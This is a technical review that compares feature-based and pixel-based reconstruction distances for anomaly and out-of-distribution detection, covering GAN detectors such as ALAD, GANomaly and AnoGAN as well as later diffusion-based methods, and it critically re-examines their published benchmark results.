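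Averaging does not change the fact that features have no natural unit. Discriminators of this kind typically use leaky ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and shrink negative ones by a constant factor. If all the weights and constants leading into the feature layer are multiplied by ten, and the weights leading out of it are divided by ten, the discriminator's output stays the same for every input, but every L1 feature distance becomes ten times as large and every squared distance a hundred times as large. The same weight, whether κ or 0.1, could therefore balance the pixel and feature terms differently in two training runs that produced equivalent discriminators. ALAD has no pixel term, so rescaling the whole layer would not change the order of its scores, but rescaling a single feature could. Spectral normalisation limits such rescaling because it fixes the overall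 scale of a layer's weights.

### GANomaly: the gap between latent vectors

A reconstruction can also go back through an encoder. Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018) built their detector, *GANomaly*, around this idea. An encoder G_E maps the input to a latent vector, a decoder turns the vector into the reconstruction x̂, and another encoder, E, maps x̂ to a latent vector of the same length. The encoders have the same architecture but separate weights. The score is the distance between the two vectors:

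A(x) = ‖G_E(x) − E(x̂)‖₁

The discriminator's features are used only during training, when the generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses: a feature-matching loss and the distance between latent vectors, each with a weight of 1, and the L1 pixel distance, with a weight of 50. Pixel error therefore strongly influences how the model learns to reconstruct, but it is not part of the anomaly score. The latent vectors are short (100 numbers worked best in a test on handwritten digits), so comparing them involves far fewer values than ALAD's comparison does.

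Akcay and colleagues reason that G_E can encode an unfamiliar object but the decoder cannot reconstruct it, so the reconstruction lacks the object, as does the latent vector that E computes from the reconstruction. In one of their experiments, however, a model trained without the digit 2 did reconstruct 2s, and the latent vectors still provided enough information to detect them. They conclude that comparing latent vectors can work when comparing images fails.

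One possible explanation is that GANomaly uses separate encoders. If x̂ equals x exactly, every pixel distance is zero, and so is every distance between discriminator features, because the same network receives the same input twice. GANomaly's score becomes ‖G_E(x) − E(x)‖₁, which can still be positive. For example, suppose the input is a single number, G_E(x) = 2x and E(x) = x + 1. The encoders agree at x = 1, which can represent the normal data, but at x = 3 they output 6 and 4, so the score is 2 despite a perfect reconstruction.

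*Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) compared the original score, which uses two separate encoders, with a variant that uses G_E for both images. The variant is zero whenever the reconstruction is perfect, even for an anomaly, because a single encoder always gives identical images identical vectors. Training makes the separate encoders agree on normal data but does not constrain them on anomalies, so an anomaly that the model reconstructs well may or may not produce a gap between their vectors.

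## Did the feature distance beat the pixel distance in the GAN experiments?

Zenati and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained ALAD on two tabular and two image datasets, then computed four anomaly scores from its reconstructions: L1, L2, a logit score based on D_xx's output, and ALAD's feature distance A(x). The table gives the averages and spreads they report.

| Score | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) | SVHN (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) |
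|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.919 ± 0.063 | 0.473 ± 0.026 | 0.578 ± 0.020 | 0.607 ± 0.101 |
| L2 | 0.939 ± 0.016 | 0.467 ± 0.021 | 0.583 ± 0.020 | 0.601 ± 0.109 |
| Logit | 0.929 ± 0.017 | 0.382 ± 0.086 | 0.504 ± 0.019 | 0.540 ± 0.078 |
| Features | 0.950 ± 0.002 | 0.515 ± 0.021 | 0.575 ± 0.027 | 0.607 ± 0.120 |

The feature distance performed best on both tabular datasets but had no meaningful advantage on images. On SVHN it finished slightly behind both pixel distances. On CIFAR-10 it led L1 by 0.0006, or about six more correctly ranked pairs in every 10,000. That lead is far too small to support Zenati and colleagues' description of it as better detection.

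Their argument predicts the reverse. They rejected pixel distance because images with similar visual features can be far apart in pixel space, and that reason doesn't apply to a table of heart measurements.

The evidence against the logit is stronger. It was the worst score on three of the four datasets, and on SVHN it did no better than chance.

### How large the gaps are

The precision and recall on Arrhythmia are consistent with each run flagging 34 patients in a test set with 32 anomalies. On average, the feature distance caught 17.0 of the 32, L1 caught 15.6, L2 15.4 and the logit 12.6. Flagging 34 patients at random would catch about five. The feature distance found one or two more anomalies per run than L1.

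That lead of 0.04 over L1 is probably real. Zenati and colleagues averaged ten runs, and if the spreads are standard deviations, the lead is about four times its standard error. On KDD99, the lead of 0.011 over L2 is only about twice its standard error.

In the code that Zenati and colleagues released, the setting that turns on spectral normalisation has no effect on the networks for tabular data. If the published ablation study used this code, its versions with and without spectral normalisation were the same model on Arrhythmia, yet they scored 0.515 and 0.491. Chance alone would then account for a gap of 0.024, more than half of the feature distance's lead over L1.

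On KDD99, the feature distance gave the most consistent results, with a spread of 0.002, against 0.016 for L2 and 0.063 for L1. One bad run could explain most of L1's poor results, since nine runs at 0.94 and one at 0.74 would average 0.92 with a spread of 0.06. The features may have helped mainly by avoiding an occasional failed run.

The spreads are less informative for CIFAR-10 because they mostly reflect how much the ten classes differ in difficulty. Comparing two scores class by class would be fairer, but Zenati and colleagues plot those results without tabulating them.

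Features plausibly help on tabular data because the raw Arrhythmia columns have uneven scales, which a discriminator can learn to correct. Zenati and colleagues did not test an L1 distance with each column's error rescaled, so their result does not show whether the benefit came from adversarial features or from sensible scaling.

### What the released code shows about the logit

The logit score as printed has the wrong sign for an anomaly score, and the released code suggests this is a notation error. In Zenati and colleagues' version of AnoGAN, which they include as a baseline, the score based on the discriminator's output is its cross-entropy with the label for real data. This equals −log D, which rises as an image looks less real.

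The results also suggest that the logit score had the right sign. On KDD99, it caught 94% of the anomalies by flagging a fifth of the inputs. A reversed score could have done so only if D_xx had rated the reconstructions of anomalies as the most faithful, but L1 and L2 show that they were the worst. On images the sign hardly matters. Reversing a score changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so 0.504 and 0.540 would become 0.496 and 0.460.

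The code may also explain why the logit fails on images. In the released code for SVHN and CIFAR-10, D_xx joins an image and its reconstruction along their height, which puts the reconstruction below the input in a single picture 64 pixels tall and 32 pixels wide. Zenati and colleagues write only that D_xx concatenates the two, which most readers would take to mean stacking them as colour channels, so that each filter covers the same patch of both. The same line of code is correct for tabular data, where it puts the reconstructed columns after the original ones.

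In the tall picture, a pixel and its reconstruction are 32 rows apart, but a feature in the second convolutional layer covers only 13 rows. No feature can compare the two. The final layer then adds up the features with fixed weights. Apart from a few features at the seam between the images, the logit is therefore a sum of two separate terms:

logit(x, x̂) ≈ a(x) + b(x̂)

A function of this form cannot detect whether two images match. For two different photographs x₁ and x₂, the logits of the matched pairs (x₁, x₁) and (x₂, x₂) add up to a(x₁) + b(x₁) + a(x₂) + b(x₂). The logits of the mismatched pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₁) have the same sum, so the discriminator cannot give both matched pairs higher logits than both mismatched ones. It can learn only whether the second image looks like a photograph or a reconstruction. If the reconstruction of a truck looks like any other reconstruction,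 the logit does not indicate whether it matches the truck.

This would explain why the D_xx logit worked well on KDD99 but was close to chance on images. In the tabular networks, D_xx can compare a record with its reconstruction because every unit of its first layer receives both, whereas D_xx in the image networks cannot make this comparison.

The layout would also change what ALAD's feature distance measures on images. The upper half has the same features for (x, x) and (x, x̂), so they cancel. Apart from the seam, this leaves the difference between the features of x and x̂, each computed separately. This is the kind of feature distance AnoGAN uses, but taken from only two convolutional layers. The layout would also mean that D_xx did not enforce cycle-consistency on images, just as Li and colleagues' discriminator did not when it received one image at a time.

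All of this assumes that the published image results came from the released code. If they did, ALAD's image experiments did not test features that compare an image with its reconstruction.

### AnoGAN and EGBAD

The papers on AnoGAN and EGBAD mostly compare a feature distance with the discriminator's output, not with a pixel distance. Their experiments vary only the discriminator term, which has a tenth of the weight in both anomaly scores.

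For AnoGAN, Schlegl and colleagues trained one GAN on healthy retinal tissue and tested three ways to use it. The first was AnoGAN's own score, which uses the feature distance as its discriminator term. The second used the older term, based on the discriminator's output, in both the search and the score. The third used the discriminator's output for the query image, with no reconstruction. They counted a patch as anomalous if it contained at least one pixel of fluid, and chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

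| Score | AUROC | Patches with fluid caught | Other patches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance and features | 0.89 | 73% | 11% |
| Pixel distance and older output term | 0.88 | 76% | 15% |
| Discriminator's output alone | 0.72 | 51% | 10% |

Replacing the output term with features raised the AUROC by 0.01. Schlegl and colleagues report no spread, and the 8,192 test patches came from only 20 people, so a difference this small could easily vanish with 20 different people. They found that the feature term beat the output term when each was used alone, but the complete scores nearly tied. They attribute this to the pixel residual, concluding that it gives good results alone and that their changes add a slight improvement.

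The gap between 0.72 and 0.89 is much larger, but it does not show how much the features help. Unlike the other two scores, the discriminator output alone uses no reconstruction, and the score with the older term already had most of the gain.

Zenati and colleagues tested EGBAD on handwritten digits and on KDD99. For the digits, they treated each digit in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve over three random seeds. The version that used the discriminator's features did better than the version that used its output. They took this as a sign that the features are informative about anomalies.

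The result was the opposite on KDD99, where the output version reached an average F1 of 0.937 over ten runs and the feature version 0.906. The spreads were 0.044 and 0.069, so the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. Nearly all of the difference came from precision, which was 0.920 for the output version and 0.870 for the feature version. Recall was nearly equal, at 0.958 and 0.952.

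EGBAD's output term is at least as good as its feature term on the tabular dataset where ALAD's features did best. This fits poorly with Zenati and colleagues' later argument for ALAD that the discriminator's output becomes uninformative at equilibrium. However, both EGBAD scores put 90% of their weight on the raw-input distance, which may account for most of their performance, and no version of the experiment removes that distance. Han and colleagues' weight sweep is better evidence that the feature term contributes something, because detection improved when the features got more weight.

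### ALAD against other detectors

Zenati and colleagues also compared ALAD with AnoGAN, isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), DSEBM and DAGMM. The one-class SVM learns a boundary around the normal data. DSEBM, an energy-based model built like an autoencoder, has one score based on reconstruction and another based on energy. DAGMM fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to an autoencoder's latent vectors and reconstruction errors. The table below adds a row for ALAD scored by plain L2, taken from the comparison of the four scores.

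| Detector | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) | SVHN (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.795 | 0.458 | 0.503 | 0.584 |
| Isolation forest | 0.929 | 0.530 | 0.516 | 0.603 |
| DSEBM, reconstruction | 0.733 | 0.151 | 0.529 | 0.607 |
| DSEBM, energy | 0.740 | 0.460 | 0.524 | 0.596 |
| DAGMM | 0.937 | 0.498 | not tested | not tested |
| AnoGAN | 0.887 | 0.424 | 0.541 | 0.595 |
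| ALAD with L2 | 0.939 | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.601 |
| ALAD with features | 0.950 | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.607 |

ALAD led on three of the four datasets. On SVHN, the lead came from the model, not the feature distance, because ALAD with L2 beat AnoGAN by more than ALAD with features did. On CIFAR-10, ALAD averaged 0.6072 and DSEBM 0.6071, and ALAD came first in five of the ten classes.

On KDD99, ALAD matched DAGMM with L2 and beat it with the feature distance. On Arrhythmia, ALAD would have fallen behind DAGMM if it had used L2.

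Isolation forest beat ALAD on Arrhythmia, with an F1 of 0.530 against 0.515. It caught an average of 17.5 patients per run, compared with 17.0 for ALAD. Zenati and colleagues suspect that the dataset is too small for neural networks. It has about 380 normal records, each with 274 columns. Isolation forest doesn't use a GAN, an encoder or reconstruction, and they ran it with the default settings of a standard software library.

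The comparison omits EGBAD, although its output version had reached 0.937 on KDD99. The tabular results for the one-class SVM, DSEBM and DAGMM came from earlier papers, which mattered for the comparison.

### The KDD99 protocol

The feature distance did best on KDD99, but the test protocol there is a poor imitation of intrusion detection. Because attacks outnumber ordinary connections in the dataset, Zenati and colleagues followed earlier work in treating attacks as normal data. The detector learns what attacks look like and flags ordinary traffic. A real system has to learn ordinary traffic, which may be more varied, and catch previously unrecorded attacks. Škvára and colleagues used the same data with the labels reversed, treating 97,276 ordinary connections as normal and 396,742 attacks as anomalies.

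The dataset also contains many duplicate records. A random split puts copies of the same attack in both the training half and the test half, so a model can do well on much of the test by memorising training records.

The threshold causes further problems. The protocol flags the 20% of test inputs with the highest scores, and 19.7% of the inputs are anomalies. The threshold therefore depends on knowing how common anomalies are, which is one of the hardest things to determine in practice. If only 2% of the inputs were anomalies, a detector that ranked all of them first would have a recall of 1 at the same threshold, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 would be 0.18.

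ALAD reports precision, recall and F1, but all three give the same information when the number of flagged inputs is fixed, because each then depends only on the number of anomalies caught. On KDD99, recall is therefore always about 1.6% higher than precision.

The KDD99 scores for AnoGAN also contain a misprint. Zenati and colleagues report a precision of 0.8786, a recall of 0.8297 and an F1 of 0.8865, and the ALAD paper repeats these numbers. They cannot all be correct, because F1 in any single run is at most the mean of precision and recall, so the average F1 cannot exceed the mean of the two averages, 0.854. Given the fixed ratio, a precision of 0.8786 implies a recall of about 0.8927 and an F1 of 0.8856. The printed recall and F1 each look like these values with two digits swapped, so AnoGAN's true F1 was probably about 0.886.

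EGBAD's feature version had a recall 9% higher than its precision, so in some runs it must have flagged more than the fixed 20% of the inputs. That would happen if many records tied at the threshold, which is likely in a dataset full of duplicates. If so, the output distance may have beaten the feature distance on KDD99 partly because of how the program handled ties.

### Independent tests on tabular data

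Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022) retested ALAD and eleven other methods on five tabular datasets in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. They trained each neural network 20 times on half of the normal data and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They scaled all columns to a common range and chose the threshold that gave each method its best F1. Finding that threshold requires labels, so the results are the best each method could achieve.

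Besides KDD99 and Arrhythmia, the datasets were NSL-KDD (a version of KDD99 with most duplicates removed), CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (16 million records of simulated attacks on a company network) and Thyroid (a small medical dataset). The table shows the F1 scores of ALAD and three simpler methods. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

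| Dataset | ALAD | Plain autoencoder | LOF | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.921 | 0.961 | 0.911 | 0.930 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.590 | 0.715 | 0.638 | 0.454 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.574 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.635 |
| Thyroid | 0.686 | 0.590 | 0.686 | 0.681 |

ALAD did better than the plain autoencoder on KDD99 and Thyroid but worse on the other three datasets. On Arrhythmia, where its features had looked most useful, it did worse than all three simple methods. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that ALAD does not stand out from other reconstruction-based detectors, which they find unsurprising because it also relies on a reconstruction objective.

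Once all columns had the same scale, the plain autoencoder, which detects anomalies by their reconstruction error, beat ALAD on Arrhythmia by 0.04. This fits the idea that the features mainly compensated for differences in scale between columns. But the test did not compare scores within ALAD, so it does not show whether a raw-input distance would have done better on the same reconstructions.

In the retest, two older methods, the one-class SVM and DSEBM's reconstruction score, also overtook ALAD on both datasets. On KDD99, Zenati and colleagues had copied F1 scores of 0.795 for the SVM and 0.733 for DSEBM, while Alvarez and colleagues measured 0.967 and 0.980. On Arrhythmia, the SVM rose from 0.458 to 0.635 and DSEBM from 0.151 to 0.601. Some of the increase must come from the better threshold and the larger share of anomalies in the test set. But ALAD was tested under the same conditions,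 and its F1 rose only from 0.950 to 0.959 on KDD99 and from 0.515 to 0.574 on Arrhythmia. Alvarez and colleagues add that the DSEBM code in ALAD's own repository gives results close to theirs and far from those in the ALAD paper.

On KDD99, one method reached an F1 of 0.891 and all the others scored above 0.9, so Alvarez and colleagues recommend the dataset only as a basic sanity check. They prefer CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.718 and ALAD came sixth of the thirteen entries.

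One of their criticisms seems to be mistaken. They write that ALAD's tests kept every anomaly, while the figures copied from earlier papers came from tests that had discarded half of them. But ALAD's tests seem to have discarded half as well. Its precision and recall on KDD99 imply that 19.7% of the test inputs were anomalies, and keeping every anomaly would have raised that share to about 33%. On Arrhythmia, the test set had about 32 anomalies, about half of the 66 in the dataset.

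### Feature matching under different tuning

Škvára and colleagues tested f-AnoGAN and a GAN trained with feature matching, which they call fmGAN, but not ALAD. The fmGAN generator minimises the usual adversarial loss plus the squared distance between the discriminator features of real and generated data. The anomaly score is 1 − D(x), where D(x) is the discriminator's output, and involves no reconstruction. The fmGAN results can therefore show whether features help to train a detector, but they give no evidence about feature distance as a score.

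For each method and dataset, they tried 100 random configurations and selected the best one in two ways. In the first, they put half of the available anomalies in the validation set and chose the configuration with the highest AUROC there. In the second, the validation set contained only normal data, and they chose the model that gave those data the lowest anomaly scores.

fmGAN is the GAN variant that came first on semantic anomalies with tuning and last without it. Across the 20 classes of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, its mean AUROC was 0.73 when known anomalies were available, while no other method exceeded 0.64. Without them, its AUROC was 0.50 in every class.

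An AUROC of exactly 0.50 in all 20 classes suggests that the selected models gave every image the same score. The selection rule makes this likely, because a discriminator that outputs 1 for everything has the lowest possible anomaly score on normal data and would be selected over any discriminator that has learned something. The last place is probably due more to this rule than to feature matching.

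The first place also needs a qualification, because half of the anomalies in CIFAR-10 is 27,000 labelled images, more than most people who need an anomaly detector have. Škvára and colleagues suggest that as the number of known anomalies grows, the task approaches supervised classification, with the settings acting like trained weights. They also report that GAN-based models were the least robust to poorly chosen settings.

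Their image experiments include no ordinary GAN, so they can't show whether feature matching is why fmGAN ranked first. The tabular experiments do include one, and compare 24 methods on 40 datasets. fmGAN had an average rank of 11.4 and the ordinary GAN 12.0 when known anomalies were available, and 14.8 and 15.4 when they were not. Feature matching helped slightly in both cases, but fmGAN still ranked near the middle with known anomalies and below it without them.

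The closest comparison between feature and pixel distances is between f-AnoGAN and a variational autoencoder. In Škvára and colleagues' implementation, f-AnoGAN's score included a distance between discriminator features, while the autoencoder's score was based on pixel error. On semantic anomalies, both had a mean AUROC of 0.64 with tuning, and without it f-AnoGAN had 0.56 and the autoencoder 0.55. On statistical anomalies, f-AnoGAN had 0.93 and the autoencoder 0.92 with tuning, but without it f-AnoGAN had 0.84 and the autoencoder 0.89. f-AnoGAN showed no consistent advantage, though the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the features.

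Small differences on CIFAR-10 are also weak evidence of whether a detector has learned what an object is. For the airplane class, Škvára and colleagues built a deliberately crude detector that treats images with many blue pixels as normal. Its AUROC was 0.68, the same as the tuned variational autoencoder's.

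## Do other feature spaces work better than the discriminator's?

ALAD's discriminator learned its features from the same normal images as the rest of the detector, and on photographs, error in those features ranked anomalies no better than pixel error did. A discriminator trained on pictures of cats only has to separate real cats from generated ones, and never has to distinguish fur from metal. A network trained on a large and varied collection of photographs has had to make such distinctions, so its features may capture differences between an input and its reconstruction that a discriminator's features would miss.

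Most tests of feature spaces other than the discriminator's use newer generative models than the early GANs, mainly diffusion models. Several of these tests keep the reconstructions fixed and change only the distance measure, as Zenati and colleagues did with ALAD's four scores.

### How LPIPS works

The usual distance of this type is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Despite its name, it is larger for images that differ more. It uses a network such as AlexNet or VGG, trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images.

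1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of several layers. At each position in a layer, the activations form a list with one number per channel.
2. Divide each list by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a fixed weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

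Zhang and colleagues fitted the channel weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original.

Suppose a layer has two channels, both with weight 1, and the input's activations at some position are (3, 4). Step 2 scales them to (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstruction's activations are (4, 3), they become (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If they are (6, 8), they also become (0.6, 0.8), and the position contributes 0. Step 2 removes the arbitrary scale that makes discriminator features hard to weigh against pixels, but it also hides any change that multiplies all the activations at a position by the same factor.

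A detector that uses LPIPS no longer depends on normal data alone. ImageNet contains cats, ships and trucks, so a detector whose normal class is cats benefits indirectly from pictures of things it should flag. This isn't a drawback for someone who just wants a working detector, since pretrained networks are free to download, but it makes a comparison with ALAD unequal.

### Changing only the distance

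A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It can also fill in missing parts of an existing image, which is called inpainting. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses inpainting in a detector called LMD. LMD divides an image into an 8 by 8 grid, blanks out half of the squares in a checkerboard pattern, and fills them in with a diffusion model trained only on normal data. It does this ten times, alternating which half is blank. The anomaly score is the median of the ten distances between the original and the filled-in images.

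They compared four distances on three pairs of datasets, treating the first dataset in each pair as normal. SSIM is the patch-based similarity index that Bergmann and colleagues used on fabrics. The SimCLRv2 distance compares whole-image representations from a pretrained network. The table gives AUROC.

| Pair | Mean squared pixel error | SSIM | LPIPS | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.713 |
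| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| KMNIST against MNIST | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.920 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but of other classes, and KMNIST contains cursive Japanese characters. LPIPS beat pixel error on all three pairs. But on the hardest pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, even SSIM did slightly better than LPIPS, and the SimCLRv2 distance led by 0.09.

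The AUROC of 0.155 means that a random house number from SVHN scored lower than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 85% of the time, because pixel error is biased towards simple images. Even a poor guess at a missing square of a house number has nearly the right pixel values, while a plausible guess for a photograph of a frog on gravel still leaves a large error.

Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.155 into 0.845, but it would be the wrong choice if the normal and anomalous datasets were swapped. In the same study, an ordinary autoencoder scored by pixel error had an AUROC of 0.025 with CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, and 0.981 the other way round, for a total of 1.006. If a score depended only on how intricate an image is, and not on the training data, the two figures would add up to exactly 1, because swapping the two test sets turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. AnoGAN's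 figures, 0.120 and 0.967, add up to 1.087, and LMD's with LPIPS, 0.992 and 0.914, add up to 1.906.

AnoGAN's score is mostly pixel error, and its AUROC of 0.120 is also close to the 0.155 of diffusion inpainting with pixel error. On this pair, then, replacing the GAN with a diffusion model made little difference when the error was measured in pixels. Replacing the pixel error with another distance raised diffusion inpainting's AUROC to 0.992.

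In *SR-OOD*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with a GAN. Their detector shrinks an image to a lower resolution, and a repair network made of an encoder and a pretrained StyleGAN generator tries to restore it. The score does not use the discriminator. The table shows the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as normal data.

| Anomalies | Squared pixel error | Both | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
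| SVHN | 0.269 | 0.847 | 0.946 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.706 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.785 | 0.874 | 0.842 |
| Textures | 0.380 | 0.858 | 0.927 |

The gain from LPIPS ranges from 0.68 on house numbers to 0.06 on iSUN, where the combination did best. Sun and colleagues trained the repair network on a weighted sum of squared pixel error and LPIPS, so the training loss does not obviously favour either score. They chose how far to shrink the images by the AUROC on a validation set, which requires known anomalies, so the absolute figures are somewhat optimistic.

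LPIPS alone was not enough. Even with LPIPS, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.700 when the network received the image at full resolution and only had to reproduce it.

### Where pixel error still wins

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest of these comparisons, and its results are less favourable to LPIPS. Its detector adds noise to an image at 100 different strengths and uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the image from each noisy version. The stronger the noise, the less the model can follow the input and the more of the picture it has to generate. This range of noise strengths replaces the fixed bottleneck of an autoencoder or GAN, whose latent vector has the same length for every input.

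They measured the pixel error and LPIPS of each reconstruction and converted each measurement into a Z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is from the average for normal validation images. For example, if normal images have an average error of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 0.05 has a Z-score of 3. The anomaly score is the mean of all the Z-scores. Unlike the fixed weights in AnoGAN's score, Z-scores put the pixel and feature terms on the same scale using only normal data.

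| Normal data | Anomalies | Pixel error | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

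LPIPS avoids the worst failures, such as the score of 0.402 on SVHN house numbers. But with CIFAR-10 as normal data it failed to separate faces from CIFAR-10 images, and with SVHN as normal data it did worse than pixel error. SVHN images are simpler than the anomalies, so pixel error's bias towards simple images helps detection there.

The full experiment also used mirrored and upside-down copies of the normal images as anomalies, which brought the total to 15 pairs. Pixel error had the higher AUROC on eight pairs, LPIPS on six, and they tied on one. The mean AUROC was 0.717 for pixel error, 0.748 for LPIPS and 0.795 for the combination, which was the best or joint best on 11 pairs. Graham and colleagues conclude that the two distances complement each other. These results suggest using both when it isn't known what the anomalies will look like.

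There is similar but weaker evidence from variational autoencoders. In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) trained one for the German railways that also classifies its input by the nearest of several learned prototypes. Its anomaly score combines LPIPS with a measure based on distances to the prototypes. They report that LPIPS detected anomalies well even when they had trained the model on pixel error, and that pixel error was generally the worse score, but they give no figures for pixel error as a score. Models trained on pixel error blurred both familiar and unfamiliar images.

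The complete detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 on handwritten digits, even for anomalies that resembled them. With ImageNet as normal data, it reached 0.696 on similar anomalies and 0.801 on very different ones, while a method that measures the distance to the nearest training images in a classifier's feature space reached 0.808 and 0.980. In the railway's own test, with pictures of trains and people as normal data and 5,001 wrongly detected objects as anomalies, the detector was among the best methods, with 0.888. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute this result to the uniformity of the pictures, which come from a fixed-angle camera on a commuter train.

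None of these four studies tried a discriminator's features on its reconstructions, so none compared them directly with pretrained features. Pretrained features often beat pixels by a wide margin, while ALAD's discriminator features did not, so pretrained features are probably the better choice for photographs.

### The features of the classifier being protected

LPIPS measures how alike two images look to a person, which doesn't always show whether an image is anomalous. In *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that a normal photograph with rich and unusual content may look quite different after a diffusion model regenerates it, and that an anomaly that shares textures and local patterns with the normal data may look much the same.

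Both problems are worse for varied photographs than for faces or digits. Fang and colleagues used all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark as normal data and four other collections of photographs as anomalies. LMD's average AUROC was 0.545, and the detector of Graham and colleagues scored 0.493, no better than guessing.

Their own method, DDR, drops the perceptual distance. Such detectors often screen inputs for a classifier, so that it only receives the kind it has learned to classify. DDR compares the input and its reconstruction using that classifier's features and outputs.

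1. The classifier predicts a label for the input x. A diffusion model adds noise to x and then removes it, guided by the predicted label, which yields x̂.
2. The classifier processes both images, giving features h(x) and h(x̂) from its last hidden layer, and a list of logits for each, with one logit per class.
3. DDR projects the features and logits of x̂ onto the main directions in which the training data vary, which removes traces of the anomaly that survived in the reconstruction.
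4. It measures the distance between the two feature lists and the ratio between the two images' energies, and combines them into one score.

The feature distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature varies in the training data. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a difference of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and as 2 in the second, where it is more unusual. ALAD's L1 distance gives both features the same weight.

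The energy is log Σ exp(zᵢ), where the zᵢ are the classifier's logits. It is high when the classifier strongly favours some class. With three classes, an unfamiliar input might produce the logits (3, 3, 3), with an energy of about 4.1. The diffusion model pulls the reconstruction towards a familiar class, so its logits might be (10, 0, 0), with an energy of about 10. The ratio of the input's energy to the reconstruction's is then 0.41, whereas for a normal input it should be close to 1.

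The table shows the average AUROC over the four sets of anomalies for two classifiers. DiffGuard uses the classifier to steer the diffusion model towards a reconstruction with a different meaning, but then compares the input and the reconstruction by perceptual distance. Mahalanobis++ scores the input's own features, without a reconstruction.

| Detector | Protecting a ResNet-50 | Protecting a DenseNet-121 |
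|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| DiffGuard | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| DDR | 0.847 | 0.859 |

DDR outperforms LMD by at least 0.30, but the two methods differ in both their reconstructions and their distances. Fang and colleagues did not score DDR's reconstructions with LPIPS, so how much of the gain comes from the classifier's features is unknown. Within DDR, the feature distance alone reached 0.808 and the energy ratio alone reached 0.718. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a Euclidean distance between normalised features lowered performance by about 0.02.

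DDR's gain over Mahalanobis++, which uses the classifier's features without diffusion or reconstruction, is less impressive. It was 0.004 with the ResNet-50 and 0.058 with the DenseNet-121, so the benefit depends on the classifier. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, DDR with the ResNet-50 still accepted 52% of the anomalies.

A distance in the classifier's features may also inherit the classifier's mistakes. One of the four sets, ImageNet-O, contains images chosen because they fool a ResNet-50. On that set, DDR reached 0.691 with the ResNet-50 and 0.823 with the DenseNet-121.

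### Reconstructing the features themselves

If images are best compared by their features, a detector can reconstruct the features instead of the pixels. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) does this with EfficientNet-b4, a network pretrained on ImageNet. The method takes the outputs of the network's first five stages, averages each channel over the whole image, and joins the results into a list of 720 numbers. A small diffusion model, trained only on normal images, learns to restore these lists after noise is added. An input counts as an anomaly if the model restores its list badly.

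With CIFAR-10 as normal data, their best detector had an average AUROC of 0.997 over seven sets of anomalies, against 0.782 for the pixel-based diffusion detector of Graham and colleagues. It also processed about 1,000 images a second, compared with 11. The anomalies were house numbers, scenes, clothing and various handwritten or printed characters, which look little like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so these were not the most difficult cases.

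Pretrained features alone were not enough. When Yang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with an autoencoder that reconstructed the same features, the average score fell to 0.812. With faces as normal data, the autoencoder scored 0.417, while the diffusion model scored above 0.99. The diffusion model worked best with between about 3 and 10 steps of noise out of 100. With almost no noise, it restored familiar and unfamiliar features equally well, and with too much it restored neither.

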